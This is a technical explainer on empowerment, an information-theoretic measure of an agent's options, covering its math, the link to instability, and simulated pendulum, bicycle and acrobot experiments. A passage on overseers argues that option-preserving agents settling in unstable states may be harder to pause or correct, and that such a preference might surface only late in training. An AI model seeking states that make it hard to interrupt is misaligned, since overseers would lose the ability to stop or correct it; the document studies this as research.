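# Why agents that keep their options open move to unstable states, and what this means for human oversight

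## What it means to keep options open, and what makes a state unstable

An option-preserving agent is an artificial agent that chooses actions that keep many different futures within reach. In its pure form, it has no task or score to maximize. It needs only a model of how its actions change its surroundings, and it moves toward situations where those actions could make the most difference. Researchers have studied such agents since 2005, mostly in simulation, to explain what animals may be doing when they have no particular goal and to get useful behavior from robots without designing a reward for every job.

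A common test case is a pendulum: a rigid rod with a weight at one end and a weak motor at the hinge. When the rod hangs straight down, it stays there without help. If the motor pushes it, gravity pulls it back, so a weak motor produces only small swings. When the rod points straight up, it needs constant small corrections, because any lean makes it lean further. But from there, the motor can send it a long way left or right with a slight push. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, use this comparison to explain that the upright position offers more options because, at the bottom, every action has to work against gravity. Option-preserving agents typically end up at unstable points like the upright position and hold themselves there, according to *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* (2017).

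### Where the idea came from

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, three computer scientists at the University of Hertfordshire, proposed the rule of thumb "everything else being equal, keep your options open." In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, they looked for a measure of how good a situation is that would work for any agent in any environment. They took a hint from the board game Othello, where strong players try to keep many moves available. In a companion paper, *Empowerment* (2005), they argued that goods as different as sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and money in a person's bank account all widen the range of things the organism could do next.

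The idea is older than the 2005 papers, which added a way to calculate the number of choices. The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had already adopted the maxim "I shall act always so as to increase the total number of choices", which *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites as a forerunner.

### Counting options

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv named their measure empowerment. It is the largest amount of information, in bits, that an agent's possible actions from a state can carry into its later states. The definition comes from communication theory, with the agent as the sender, the world as a noisy telephone line, and the later state as the message that arrives. If an observer could tell from the later state which of many action sequences the agent had performed, then the actions carried a lot of information and the agent had a lot of control. Klyubin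 and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred different actions that all lead to the same result has no control.

In symbols, the empowerment of a state *s* is

$$C(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here *A* is the sequence of actions the agent might take and *S′* is the state at the end of it. The length of the sequence is the horizon, meaning how far ahead the agent looks when it counts the futures it can reach. The term *p(a)* is a probability distribution over action sequences, and the maximum picks out whichever distribution gets the most information through. The quantity *I* is the mutual information, which is a difference between two uncertainties:

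$$I(A; S' \mid s) = H(S' \mid s) - H(S' \mid A, s)$$

The first term is the uncertainty about the end state for someone who does not know what the agent did. The second is the uncertainty that remains for someone who does. Subtracting the second term removes variety that the agent does not cause. Tiomkin and colleagues give the example of an agent in front of a television that displays white noise. The picture changes constantly but independently of the agent, so the changes add nothing to its empowerment. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) restates the objective as maximizing the variety of outcomes while keeping them controllable.

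Noise can also reduce the agent's control without eliminating it. Suppose a machine has two buttons and two possible outcomes. If each button reliably produces a different outcome, empowerment is 1 bit. If each button produces the wrong outcome 11 percent of the time, empowerment falls to about half a bit, although both outcomes are still possible.

The formula becomes a simple count when the world is deterministic and has finitely many states. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, go through the steps. Each action sequence then has exactly one outcome, so the second uncertainty is zero. The first uncertainty is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, and the agent can always choose its action sequences so that they are. What remains is

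$$C(s) = \log_2 N(s)$$

where *N(s)* is the number of distinct states the agent can reach within the horizon. If it can reach 8 states, its empowerment is 3 bits. In a dead end, where every sequence of actions leaves it in the same place, it can reach 1 state and its empowerment is 0. Each doubling of the number of reachable states adds one bit.

The count is of outcomes, not actions. In an open grid where the agent can step in four directions or stay put, the 3,125 possible five-step sequences lead to only 61 cells, which gives 5.93 bits. Walls lower the figure. In a maze of 100 cells that Klyubin and colleagues tested, five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits in the worst cell to 5.52 in the best, which corresponds to 11 and 46 reachable cells. Movable objects raise empowerment. With a pushable box in the open grid, the best cell scored 7.79 bits, because the box's position is then part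 of the outcome. The agent had to be able to perceive the box for this to happen, because the original definition measures information at the agent's sensors. Measuring it in the state gives the same result when the sensors report the whole state.

Simply counting successor states doesn't work for a pendulum, because its angle varies continuously. Any two different pushes end at slightly different angles, so nearly every state would get the maximum score. In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) therefore add a little random noise, which represents the limited precision of real sensors and motors. Outcomes closer together than the noise no longer count as separate. Empowerment is then the logarithm of an *effective* number of successor states, which depends partly on the size of the noise.

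### From a score to behavior

Empowerment describes what an agent could do from a state, whether or not it does it. Salge and colleagues compare this to owning a corkscrew. Most people would rather have one than not, even if they have no wine and no plan to buy any.

The agent chooses each action by looking only one step ahead. It predicts the state each available action would lead to, calculates that state's empowerment, and takes the action with the highest value. Then it repeats the process. Suppose an agent stands at a fork where one neighboring cell gives access to 8 states, or 3 bits of empowerment, and the other is a dead end with 0 bits. It steps into the first cell and compares the neighbors again. If none of them scores higher than its current cell, it stays there rather than going on to visit the 8 states.

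In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) applied this rule to a pole hinged on a moving cart. Their agent looked one step ahead to choose an action and ten more steps to score the result, so nothing beyond eleven steps could influence its choice. The program contained no plan to balance the pole. Any long-run pattern in such an agent's behavior comes from repeating this local comparison, and the agent can get stuck in a state that is better than its neighbors but worse than one farther away.

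### Stable and unstable equilibria

An equilibrium is a state that a system stays in unless something disturbs it. The pendulum has two, one at the bottom and one at the top. The robotics course notes *Underactuated Robotics* distinguish them by where the system goes after a small displacement. The bottom equilibrium is stable because the pendulum moves back toward it from either side. The top one is unstable because a pendulum that starts slightly to the left or right of it moves further in that direction.

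The local Lyapunov exponent puts a number on this. It is the rate at which a small disturbance grows or shrinks over a short time from a given state. Lau, Amezcua and colleagues (2022), in *Supervised machine learning to estimate instabilities in chaotic systems*, write it as

$$\lambda = \frac{1}{t} \ln \frac{d(t)}{d(0)}$$

where *d(0)* is the size of the disturbance at the start and *d(t)* its size after a time *t*. A positive exponent means that the disturbance grows, and a negative one means that it dies away. For steady growth, the disturbance doubles every 0.69/λ units of time.

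Near the top, a pendulum's lean accelerates at g/L times its size, where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the length of the rod, so the lean grows exponentially at a rate of √(g/L). For a rod one meter long with all its weight at the end, the rate is about 3.1 per second, and the lean doubles roughly every 0.22 seconds once the fall is under way. A rod at rest a tenth of a degree from vertical will be leaning ten degrees after about 1.7 seconds. If the rod is four times as long, the lean grows at half the rate, which is why a broom is easier to balance on a palm than a pencil. At the bottom, gravity pulls the pendulum back toward vertical, so a small displacement swings back and forth and friction gradually removes it.

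The word "local" means that the rate depends on the state. Errors in a weather forecast, for example, grow quickly in some weather regimes and slowly in others. The ordinary Lyapunov exponent hides such differences because it averages over a very long run. The tutorial review *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026) calls the same local quantity the finite-time Lyapunov exponent. This exponent's values cluster more tightly around the long-run average as the time window gets longer. The long-run average is of little use for telling whether an agent prefers unstable states, because that requires a separate figure for each state.

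A pendulum that a good controller holds upright does not fall over, but it is still unstable in one sense. *Emergence of Physical Intelligence via Controllable Information Production* (Shah and Tiomkin, 2026) distinguishes two exponents for the same motion. The open-loop exponent applies when the motor follows commands fixed in advance, regardless of disturbances. The closed-loop exponent applies when the motor reacts to what happens along the way. For the upright pendulum, the open-loop exponent is positive, and a good controller makes the closed-loop exponent negative. The upright state is called unstable because its open-loop exponent is positive, which remains true however steadily the controller holds the pendulum.

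### Three things "fragile" can mean

People might call an upright pendulum, a busy crossroads and the edge of a cliff fragile for different reasons, but only the pendulum is unstable in the sense above.

The upright pendulum is in a fragile, or knife-edge, state, which means the system leaves that state quickly when corrections stop. Leaving such a state may do no lasting harm. For example, a pendulum that falls comes to rest at the bottom, and the motor can swing it back up.

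Some states are central, with many others close by, and some are gateways that lead to many others. Both score well on empowerment because an agent can reach a lot from them. In the maze, Klyubin and colleagues found that a cell's empowerment tended to be higher the shorter its average distance to all the other cells. Jung and colleagues computed empowerment for a simulated taxi on a grid of 25 cells and found high values in the center and low ones in the corners. They compare this to a goalkeeper who stands in the middle of the goal before a penalty kick. Empowerment also rose around the cell where a passenger was waiting, since picking up the passenger opened outcomes that were not available elsewhere. But an agent that stops acting in the middle of a maze stays there, so option-preserving agents can head for central states without preferring unstable ones.

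An agent at the edge of a cliff is close to a failure that no later action can undo. In the cart experiment of Klyubin and colleagues, empowerment dropped abruptly to zero once the pole, starting at rest, leaned past a critical angle. Beyond that angle the motor was too weak to change where the pole ended up, so it fell whatever the agent did. Researchers in this field often treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death. A state can be close to irreversible failure and still be stable, like that of a person standing on a broad, flat ledge. Action sequences that end over the edge all lead to the same outcome, so they count as only one option. Other things being equal, an agent that preserves its options therefore has a reason to keep away from the edge, if its horizon is long enough to include the fall.

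A state can have more than one of these properties. A hilltop is both unstable and central, because a ball there rolls off at the slightest nudge and can reach every surrounding valley. The upright pendulum is similar. This makes the pendulum a good illustration but a poor experiment, because an agent that moves to the upright state could be responding to the instability, to the number of places within reach, or to a connection between the two.

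Whether a state is stable matters to the agent's overseer, meaning the person or system entitled to stop, redirect or retrain it. Pausing an agent in the middle of a maze changes nothing, but if an agent is holding a pendulum upright, pausing it stops the corrections and the rod falls within seconds. If option-preserving agents seek out unstable states in general, and do so more than their tasks require, they may also be harder to interrupt, predict or correct. So far that is an inference from the physics. Klyubin and colleagues measured how many options an agent had in their experiments, but did not test switching the agent off partway through.

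## How to calculate whether instability gives an agent more options

A pendulum's reachable states can't be counted, and even on a grid the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. Tiomkin and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that the agent acts only weakly. They replace the system's equations with a linear approximation near its current path, which gives empowerment the same kind of formula as the capacity of a radio link. The formula relates an agent's options to the instability of its state and shows when instability adds very little.

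### The path with no action

The derivation starts from an equation of motion with three parts:

$$dx = f(x)\,dt + g(x)\,da + d\eta$$

Here *x* is the state, which for a pendulum is its angle and angular velocity. The function *f* describes how the system moves by itself, for example under gravity. The agent's action is *a*, and *g* determines how strongly the action affects the state. The last term, *η*, is process noise, which is random disturbance to the system's motion.

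Tiomkin and colleagues cut time into short steps and calculate the path the system would take if the action and the noise were both zero. The system would take the same path if someone paused the agent and its motors exerted no force. The agent's options are departures from this path. As long as actions and noise are small, each departure is roughly proportional to the push that caused it, and the effects of several pushes add up.

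The method treats only departures from the reference path as linear. The path follows the full equations, so different starting states have different paths and respond differently to the same push. The method can therefore give different scores to a pendulum at the top and one at the bottom. The length of the time step has little influence on the result. When Tiomkin and colleagues repeatedly halved it, the calculated empowerment converged for a pendulum at rest at the top, one at rest at the bottom, and one passing through the bottom at 5 radians per second.

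### The sensitivity matrix

Suppose the agent gives the system a small push at step *r*. The push changes the next state by an amount that depends on *g*. Every later step then stretches, shrinks or rotates that change. To find the effect on the state at step *s*, multiply all of these factors together:

$$\frac{\partial x_s}{\partial a_r} = J_{s-1}\,J_{s-2}\cdots J_{r+1}\;g(x_r)$$

Each *J* is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives that describes how a small change in the state at one step affects the state at the next step. Near an unstable state, the Jacobians amplify changes in at least one direction, so the effect of an early push keeps growing.

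Suppose a brief push changes the angular velocity of a frictionless, one-meter pendulum by 0.1 radians per second. If the pendulum was at rest upright, it moves about 4.2 degrees in the next half second, compared with about 1.8 degrees if it was at rest hanging down.

The sensitivity matrix *F* collects these effects for every pair of an earlier action and a later state. Each column belongs to one action and each row to one component of a later state. The small departures then obey

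$$\delta x = F\,\delta a + \text{noise}$$

Ordinary empowerment uses all the columns of the matrix but only the rows for the final state. Other blocks give related measures. The columns for the first action alone describe how one push affects the whole path after it. Tiomkin and colleagues relate this block to causal entropic forcing, a rule under which an agent maximizes the variety of its future paths. Their version counts only the variety that the agent's push causes.

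### From sensitivities to bits

For a single action and a single outcome, communication theory gives a simple answer. If the action contributes a variance *S* to the outcome and Gaussian noise contributes a variance *N*, the capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

An agent can usually take many actions that affect several outcomes, and the effects of those actions overlap. For example, a push now and a slightly stronger push a moment later may lead to nearly the same final state. Radio engineers face the same difficulty when several antennas transmit to several receivers at once. Telatar's *Capacity of Multi-antenna Gaussian Channels* solves it with the singular value decomposition, a standard operation that splits any matrix into independent parts.

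Applied to the sensitivity matrix, the decomposition regroups the agent's actions into patterns, each of which is a particular sequence of pushes over the whole horizon. Every pattern moves the final state in its own direction, at right angles to the others. How far it moves the state, for a pattern of standard size, is its singular value. Because the patterns do not interfere with one another, their capacities add:

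$$C = \max_{P_1 + P_2 + \cdots = P}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \log_2\!\left(1 + s_i^2 P_i\right)$$

Here *s*ᵢ is the singular value of pattern *i*, and *P*ᵢ is the part of the power budget *P* that goes to that pattern. *P* is the limit on how strongly the agent can act over the horizon, measured as the total variance of its actions.

The number of channels cannot exceed the number of actions or the number of state variables, whichever is smaller. An agent that looks half a second ahead in steps of a thousandth of a second has 500 pushes to choose. The pendulum's final state has only an angle and an angular velocity, so those 500 pushes provide at most two channels. This limit is a large part of why the method is practical. Tiomkin and colleagues say the singular values are straightforward to compute for up to a few hundred dimensions.

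The formula should use the square of the singular value, as in Telatar's derivation, but Tiomkin and colleagues and Salge and colleagues both print it with an unsquared factor that they call a singular value. Tiomkin and colleagues also use the natural logarithm, so their result has to be divided by 0.693 to give bits.

The formula applies when the noise has a variance of 1 in every direction. Real noise may be stronger in some directions, or the errors in two sensors may be correlated. Salge and colleagues deal with this by rotating and rescaling the outcomes until the noise is uniform, then changing the sensitivity matrix to match. No direction can be free of noise, because the agent could then put all its power there and transmit an unlimited amount of information, since an exact real number has infinitely many digits. The capacity would also be infinite without a limit on power, because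 the agent could space any number of outcomes far enough apart to distinguish them despite the noise.

### Dividing the power budget

The remaining step is to divide the budget among the channels. Engineers call the solution water-filling. Imagine a container with an uneven floor, where the height of the floor under channel *i* is 1/*s*ᵢ². Strong channels are the deep parts. Pour in an amount of water equal to the budget, and the depth of water above each part of the floor is that channel's share:

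$$P_i = \max\!\left(0,\ \mu - \frac{1}{s_i^2}\right)$$

The water level *μ* is the height at which the shares add up to *P*. A small budget goes entirely to the strongest channel. As the budget grows, each added unit of power brings a smaller return there. When that return falls to what the next-strongest channel would give, that channel starts to fill too.

Which state offers more empowerment can therefore depend on the budget. Suppose state A has one strong channel and one weak one, with squared singular values of 8 and 0.25, while state B has two moderate channels of 2 each. With a budget of 1, the agent in state A puts the whole budget into the strong channel and has 1.58 bits of empowerment, while state B offers only 1 bit. With a budget of 10, state B offers more, with 3.46 bits compared with 3.32 for state A.

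Salge and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in a simulated pendulum. As they raised the power budget, a ridge of high empowerment appeared around the bottom position, and the agent stayed there. A weak agent depends on its single best channel, which in the pendulum favors the upright position. A stronger agent can use all its channels, so it needs the amplification from instability less.

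### Lyapunov exponents in the directions the agent controls

The link to instability is clearest over a long horizon. Take a single early action and the state *s* steps later, and write *S*ₛ for the sensitivity of one to the other. Then let *s* grow:

$$\Lambda = \lim_{s \to \infty}\left(S_s S_s^{\top}\right)^{1/(2s)}$$

The logarithms of the eigenvalues of Λ are average growth rates per step. If the agent could push every part of the state independently, they would be the ordinary Lyapunov exponents of the system. Most agents can push only some parts of it, and Tiomkin and colleagues therefore call these rates control Lyapunov exponents. (Their formula has 1/*s* where the standard definition has 1/(2*s*), which doubles each exponent without changing the order.)

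The restriction matters because an unstable state is valuable to an option-preserving agent only if the agent can influence the instability. For example, a robot might have two upright poles on separate hinges and a motor on only one of them. Both poles are unstable, so the ordinary exponents include both, but the controlled exponents include only the pole with the motor. The other pole will also fall, but the robot can't influence when or in which direction, so that pole's instability gives the robot no additional options.

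Shah and Tiomkin later dropped the communication channel and used instability itself as the objective. Their agent maximizes the sum of the positive open-loop exponents along its planned path, minus a small penalty for effort. This objective directly rewards moving to unstable states, which was previously a side effect of counting options.

An agent that maximizes empowerment chooses actions using scores computed over a finite horizon, which was half a second in the pendulum runs of Tiomkin and colleagues. The long-horizon limit explains the connection between instability and empowerment, but over a finite horizon, the noise and the budget matter as much as the growth rate.

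### A system with one dimension

A system with a single state variable is simple enough to work through by hand. At each step, the state is multiplied by a growth factor *m*, and the agent's action and some process noise are added:

$$x_{k+1} = m\,x_k + a_k + \eta_k$$

With *m* = 0.8 the system is stable, because a disturbance shrinks by a fifth at every step. With *m* = 1 a disturbance stays the same size, and with *m* = 1.2 it grows by a fifth. The Lyapunov exponent is the natural logarithm of *m*, which gives −0.22, 0 and 0.18 per step.

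Let the agent act for 10 steps with a total action variance of 1. Someone then reads the final state with an observation noise of variance 1. Observation noise is error in reading the final state, and it limits how finely outcomes can be told apart. The last action reaches the final state unchanged. The system has multiplied the one before it by *m*, the one before that by *m*², and the first action by *m*⁹. The sensitivity matrix is therefore a single row of ten numbers, with one singular value, whose square is

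$$G = \sum_{j=0}^{9} m^{2j}$$

There is only one channel, so the whole budget goes into it and contributes a variance of *G* to the final state. Process noise of variance *q* enters at every step and goes through the same multiplications, so it contributes *qG*. Observation noise adds 1. The capacity is

$$C = \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{G}{qG + 1}\right)$$

The table gives the empowerment in bits for three levels of process noise.

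| Growth factor *m* | *G* | No process noise (*q* = 0) | Some (*q* = 0.1) | Strong (*q* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (stable) | 2.75 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 (neutral) | 10.00 | 1.73 | 1.29 | 0.47 |
| 1.2 (unstable) | 84.86 | 3.21 | 1.66 | 0.50 |

Without process noise, the unstable system offers 3.21 bits, or about nine distinguishable outcomes, compared with about two outcomes for the stable system. With a process noise of 0.1, the unstable system's advantage falls from 2.26 bits to 0.83. With a process noise of 1, the advantage is 0.10 bits, so an agent would have little reason to prefer one system to the other.

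The lead shrinks because instability amplifies the agent's actions and the process noise alike. This helps the effects of the actions stand out only from the observation noise, which is added after the amplification. When the process noise is already large, instability therefore makes those effects hardly any clearer.

With a perfect sensor, the advantage would therefore disappear. If the observation noise is zero, *G* cancels out of the formula and the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + 1/*q*), whatever the growth factor. An earlier version of the paper by Tiomkin and colleagues explains that the pendulum amplifies process noise in the same way as the control signal, so a comparison between states has to include observation noise. *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time* also proves that with process noise and a perfect sensor, capacity remains finite over an unlimited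 horizon, even if the system is unstable in every direction.

In a simulation, the researcher chooses both noise levels. If an agent settles at an unstable point, that is evidence about how it behaves with that combination of noise, power and horizon. The agent might not settle there in a noisier system.

The comparison also depends on the horizon. Over a single step, *G* is 1 for all three systems, so without process noise each offers exactly half a bit. Similarly, in the continuous-time analysis, capacity over very short horizons is proportional to the horizon and does not depend on the system's stability. Over 20 steps without process noise, the stable system offers only 0.96 bits, while the unstable one offers 5.85. Each additional step adds about 0.26 bits to the unstable system, which is its Lyapunov exponent converted into bits. Process noise stops this growth. With *q* = 0.1, doubling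 the horizon raises the unstable system's score only from 1.66 to 1.73 bits, which is almost its maximum.

The best use of the budget also differs between the systems. In the unstable one, 31 percent of the total variance goes to the first of the ten actions and about 1 percent to the last, because the effects of early actions have the most time to grow. In the stable one, the last action gets 36 percent and the first less than 1 percent. An agent in a stable system has little influence over the distant future because the effects of its early actions fade.

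### What the calculation assumes

The method depends on the agent being weak. An agent with unlimited power could force any controllable system into any state, so it would have no reason to look for states where small pushes have large effects. Tiomkin and colleagues also say that maximizing empowerment might itself make a system's motion unstable. They expect limited power to prevent this but leave the formal analysis to future work.

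The local linear approximation is least reliable for unstable systems, where the results are most interesting, because small departures from the reference path grow. In the one-dimensional example with *m* = 1.2 and no process noise, the agent's actions spread the final state with a standard deviation of 9 after 10 steps and 58 after 20. A real pendulum can't keep accelerating away from the top, because it soon swings through the bottom. Beyond that point, the linear formula still adds options that do not exist. Salge and colleagues describe a related trade-off, in which longer time steps let the agent look further ahead but make the linear approximation worse. The approximation also blurs sudden changes in what an agent can do, such as when a box comes close enough to push.

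A recent change to the method addresses part of this problem. The standard version measures empowerment using hypothetical actions centered on zero, even if the agent is in the middle of a strong push. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, center them on the agent's planned sequence of actions, so the approximation follows the path the system will actually take. Their controller is still very sensitive to the choice of horizon, and a longer horizon does not always improve its performance. They also list the remaining linear and Gaussian assumptions among the obstacles to using empowerment in more complex systems.

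Shah and Tiomkin tested the linear-Gaussian calculation as a baseline on four simulated bodies, which gives some evidence of where the approximation works. The baseline balanced a pole on a cart, but it did not keep a double pendulum, a triple pendulum or a hanging humanoid figure upright. The approximation may not be the only cause of these failures, because the baseline chose its actions without the planner used in their own method.

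The formula assumes Gaussian noise partly because this simplifies the math. If the noise has another shape but the same variance, and is independent of the agent's actions, the formula still gives a lower bound on the true capacity. But the gap between the bound and the true capacity can vary from state to state, so ranking states by their lower bounds may give the wrong order. The power budget is also a simplification, because it limits the average energy of the actions, whereas a real motor has a maximum force. Salge and colleagues knew of no method for computing the capacity directly with such hard limits when there are several channels and correlated noise. In the pendulum runs of Tiomkin and colleagues, the motor had a maximum torque of 1 newton-meter while the capacity formula used an energy budget, so the calculation only approximated the options the motor could deliver.

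The action sequences in the formula are also open-loop, so they don't respond to noise along the way. The linear model has no walls or other boundaries. Feedback and boundaries can each change which states score highest.

Finally, the agent needs to know the dynamics, at least near its current state, because the Jacobians are derivatives of the equations of motion. Tiomkin and colleagues derived the Jacobians from known equations and suggest that an agent could estimate them numerically or learn them from data. Learning introduces errors, and Salge and colleagues point out that an agent will assign lower empowerment to a state if its model of that state is uncertain. The agent then has to work out whether the state is random or just unfamiliar.

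An agent that treats its own uncertainty as process noise will probably undervalue unstable states the most. In the table, raising *q* from 0 to 0.1 lowers the result by 1.55 bits for the unstable system and by only 0.12 for the stable one. An agent with a poor model might therefore show little interest in unstable states at first and move toward them as its model improves. This is an inference from the formula, not a measured result. If it is right, a test early in training could miss a preference that appears later.

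## Experiments in which option-preserving agents settled at unstable points

If the calculation is right, a weak agent that preserves its options should move to the top of a pendulum without anyone setting that as a goal. Researchers have built many such agents in simulation, and most went to the top and stayed there. How far this supports a general tendency depends on the details of each task, such as the motor's limits and what happened to an agent that fell.

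### Swinging up a pendulum with a weak motor

Jung and colleagues started a pendulum hanging straight down and gave the agent no reward. The rod was one meter long with a mass of one kilogram. The motor could produce at most 5 newton-meters of torque, about half of what it takes to hold such a rod horizontal, so the agent could not simply push it to the top. It had to swing the rod back and forth to build up energy. The agent looked three steps ahead to score each state, which meant comparing 125 action sequences. It swung the pendulum up and kept it balanced for the rest of the 20-second run. (The main text and the appendix list different torques. The appendix has a symmetrical set from −5 to 5, while the main text has a lopsided one that includes zero twice, which is probably a misprint.)

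For comparison, Jung and colleagues computed the best behavior for an agent with the explicit goal of reaching the top as fast as possible. The option-preserving agent moved in nearly the same way, although it had no information about that goal.

Tiomkin and colleagues limited the motor to 1 newton-meter in either direction and the horizon to half a second. The pendulum reached the top after about 13 seconds when the objective was ordinary empowerment, and after about 10 seconds when it was either the control Lyapunov exponent or their version of causal entropic forcing. The agent ran the motor at full torque until then, and afterwards very small corrections were enough.

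The swing-up took at least twenty times as long as the horizon, so an agent at the bottom could not foresee the top. It reached the top by repeatedly moving to a slightly better state. This is the clearest evidence that a short-sighted agent can travel a long way to an unstable point. But Tiomkin and colleagues show only one trajectory for each objective and give no success rate over repeated runs. The three results are also not independent, because all three objectives rely on the same linear model.

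The pendulum has an advantage over most of the other test systems because nothing bad happens to an agent that stays at the bottom. The rod can swing all the way around and no state ends the run, so the agent can't have gone to the top just to avoid a crash.

### Bicycles, gymnasts and double pendulums

In the second experiment by Jung and colleagues, an agent rode a simulated bicycle at 10 kilometers per hour. It could shift the rider's weight sideways by 2 centimeters or apply a small torque to the handlebars. The researchers started the bicycle at angles up to 10 degrees from vertical, and the agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of these positions. In many of the failures, no rider could have prevented the fall. Avoiding a crash could explain why the agent kept the bicycle upright.

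Jung and colleagues treated any bicycle leaning more than 12 degrees as permanently fallen, which gave it zero empowerment by construction. The experiment shows that the agent can balance, but not that it prefers balancing to a stable alternative, because the only alternative was falling over.

Their third system was the acrobot, a two-link figure that swings from a bar like a gymnast and can use only its hips. The agent looked five steps ahead, swung the figure up into a handstand and held it there. The agent could originally apply only full torque in one direction or the other, which is too crude for balancing, so the researchers added a third action, called "balance", that used a standard controller they had designed for the handstand. This action is useful only very close to that position, so the agent still had to get there by itself, and nobody told it to choose the action.

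Some of the handstand's high score may nevertheless come from the added "balance" action and not from the instability. Far from the handstand, "balance" has the same effect as one of the other two actions, so there are only 32 different five-step sequences. Near the handstand, its effect differs from both, which raises the number to 243.

Tiomkin and colleagues got a similar result without such help. They simulated a double pendulum with a motor only at the joint between the two links, and the agent raised both links from hanging to upright within a 30-second run. This surprised them, because a motor in that position can't push the system in every direction. Their agent also swung up and balanced a pole on a cart by pushing only the cart. But when Shah and Tiomkin later used the linear-Gaussian calculation as a baseline, it failed to keep a double pendulum upright, so the earlier success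 may depend on settings such as the horizon or the torque limit.

### Agents that had to learn how the system moves

The agents described so far had the equations of motion. In another experiment, Jung and colleagues had the agent learn a model of the pendulum from its own experience. They gave actions with uncertain outcomes a score close to the maximum, which encouraged the agent to try them. The agent reached the top about 250 steps into its first 500-step episode, and its behavior settled down after three episodes.

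An agent that treats its uncertainty as process noise might be slow to value unstable states. This agent instead had a bonus for uncertainty and showed no such delay. A conventional learning algorithm with the explicit goal of reaching the top needed between 23 and 165 episodes. This comparison is biased in favor of empowerment, because the conventional algorithm also had to learn where the goal was and used a coarser model that required it to visit almost every part of the state space.

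In *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to estimate empowerment itself. One network takes a state and outputs its sensitivity matrix. Others translate observations and action sequences into a form in which the linear relation holds approximately, so the method also works with images. Applying water-filling to the matrix's singular values then gives the state's empowerment. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to collect as much empowerment as possible over time, instead of looking only one step ahead.

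Zhao and colleagues compared their method with two earlier learned estimators. All three brought a ball to the center of a box, where it could move freely in every direction. Only the new method consistently balanced a pendulum. It also worked when the agent saw the pendulum only as pairs of 64-by-64-pixel images. On a cart-pole, the agent eventually balanced the pole about as well as agents rewarded directly for keeping it vertical. The method also kept a simulated one-legged robot standing, although the researchers compared it only with random actions in that test.

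These results are weaker evidence of a tendency toward unstable points than they might seem, because Zhao and colleagues assumed the tendency from the start. Citing earlier experiments, they call convergence to an unstable equilibrium an "essential property" of empowerment and use it to judge whether an estimator is good. By that standard, an agent that settles somewhere stable has a bad estimator. For the pendulum, they could also compare the learned scores with scores calculated from the equations, but they had no such separate check for the one-legged robot.

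They also treat high empowerment as a sign of safety, reasoning that an agent with many options can act to prevent a bad outcome. This assumes that the agent keeps acting. In one of their tasks, an agent could reach its goal through a narrow tunnel or take a longer route through a wider one. Adding empowerment to the reward affected which route it preferred.

### Rewarding instability directly

Nguyen, Polani and Tiomkin (2024), in *SuPLE*, dropped the count of options and rewarded the agent for instability. The name stands for the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents. For a state *s*, the reward is

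$$r(s) = \sum_i \max\bigl(0,\ \lambda_i(s)\bigr)$$

where the λᵢ are local Lyapunov exponents, one for each dimension of the state. A frictionless one-meter pendulum at rest at the top has exponents of about +3.1 and −3.1 per second. They add up to zero, but the reward counts only the positive one. Over a long window, both exponents are close to zero at the bottom.

To estimate the exponents at a state, the algorithm starts with a set of small arrows at right angles to one another, each representing a possible disturbance. It then repeats the following steps until it reaches the horizon:

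1. Multiply each arrow by the Jacobian, which stretches, shrinks or rotates it.
2. Move the system forward by one step.
3. Make the arrows perpendicular again. Otherwise they would all turn toward the direction of fastest growth, and the slower exponents would be lost.
4. Record how much each arrow has grown or shrunk, on a logarithmic scale.

Dividing the totals by the elapsed time gives the exponents. The agent repeatedly collects data with its current policy, receives the reward for each state it visited, and improves the policy with Soft Actor-Critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

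Nguyen and colleagues compared this reward with three others: one that used only the largest exponent, a quadratic reward that penalized distance from the upright position, and a sparse reward that was 1 near that position and 0 elsewhere. For each reward and system, they trained ten models and tested each on five trajectories, for 50 test runs in total. Every training and test run started with the system hanging at rest. This is stricter than the usual practice in simulation, where researchers often reset the system to random states so that the agent sometimes starts near the goal.

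| Reward | Single pendulum | Cart-pole | Double pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of positive exponents | Solved | Solved | Solved |
| Largest exponent only | Solved | Solved | Failed |
| Quadratic | Solved | Solved, but slowly | Failed |
| Sparse | Solved | Conflicting statements | Failed |

Nguyen and colleagues contradict themselves on whether the sparse reward solved the cart-pole without random resets. They state in their summary of the findings that all the rewards did, but in their detailed discussion of the cart-pole they state that the sparse reward did not. The sparse reward more likely failed, because the detailed discussion refers to the measured test error.

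When the researchers allowed random resets, the agent could solve the double pendulum with any of the four rewards. The Lyapunov reward's advantage was therefore that it helped the agent find the upright position, since the other rewards also worked once training included states near it. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this advantage to ridges of high instability that extend far from the upright position and lead the agent toward it. They have no theory of how far such ridges reach in general.

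This agent was rewarded for settling at unstable points, so its behavior is not evidence that agents that count options will do the same. It does show that an agent can find the most unstable state of a fairly complex system without being told where it is. Unlike empowerment, the reward uses the system's own exponents whether or not the agent can influence the unstable directions, which could matter in other systems. For example, a robot with two upright poles and a motor on only one would presumably be rewarded for the instability of both.

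### Counting paths instead of outcomes

The idea that keeping options open leads to balancing also has a version from physics. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, proposed a force that pushes a system toward states with a greater variety of possible futures:

$$F(x) = T\,\nabla_x S(x, \tau)$$

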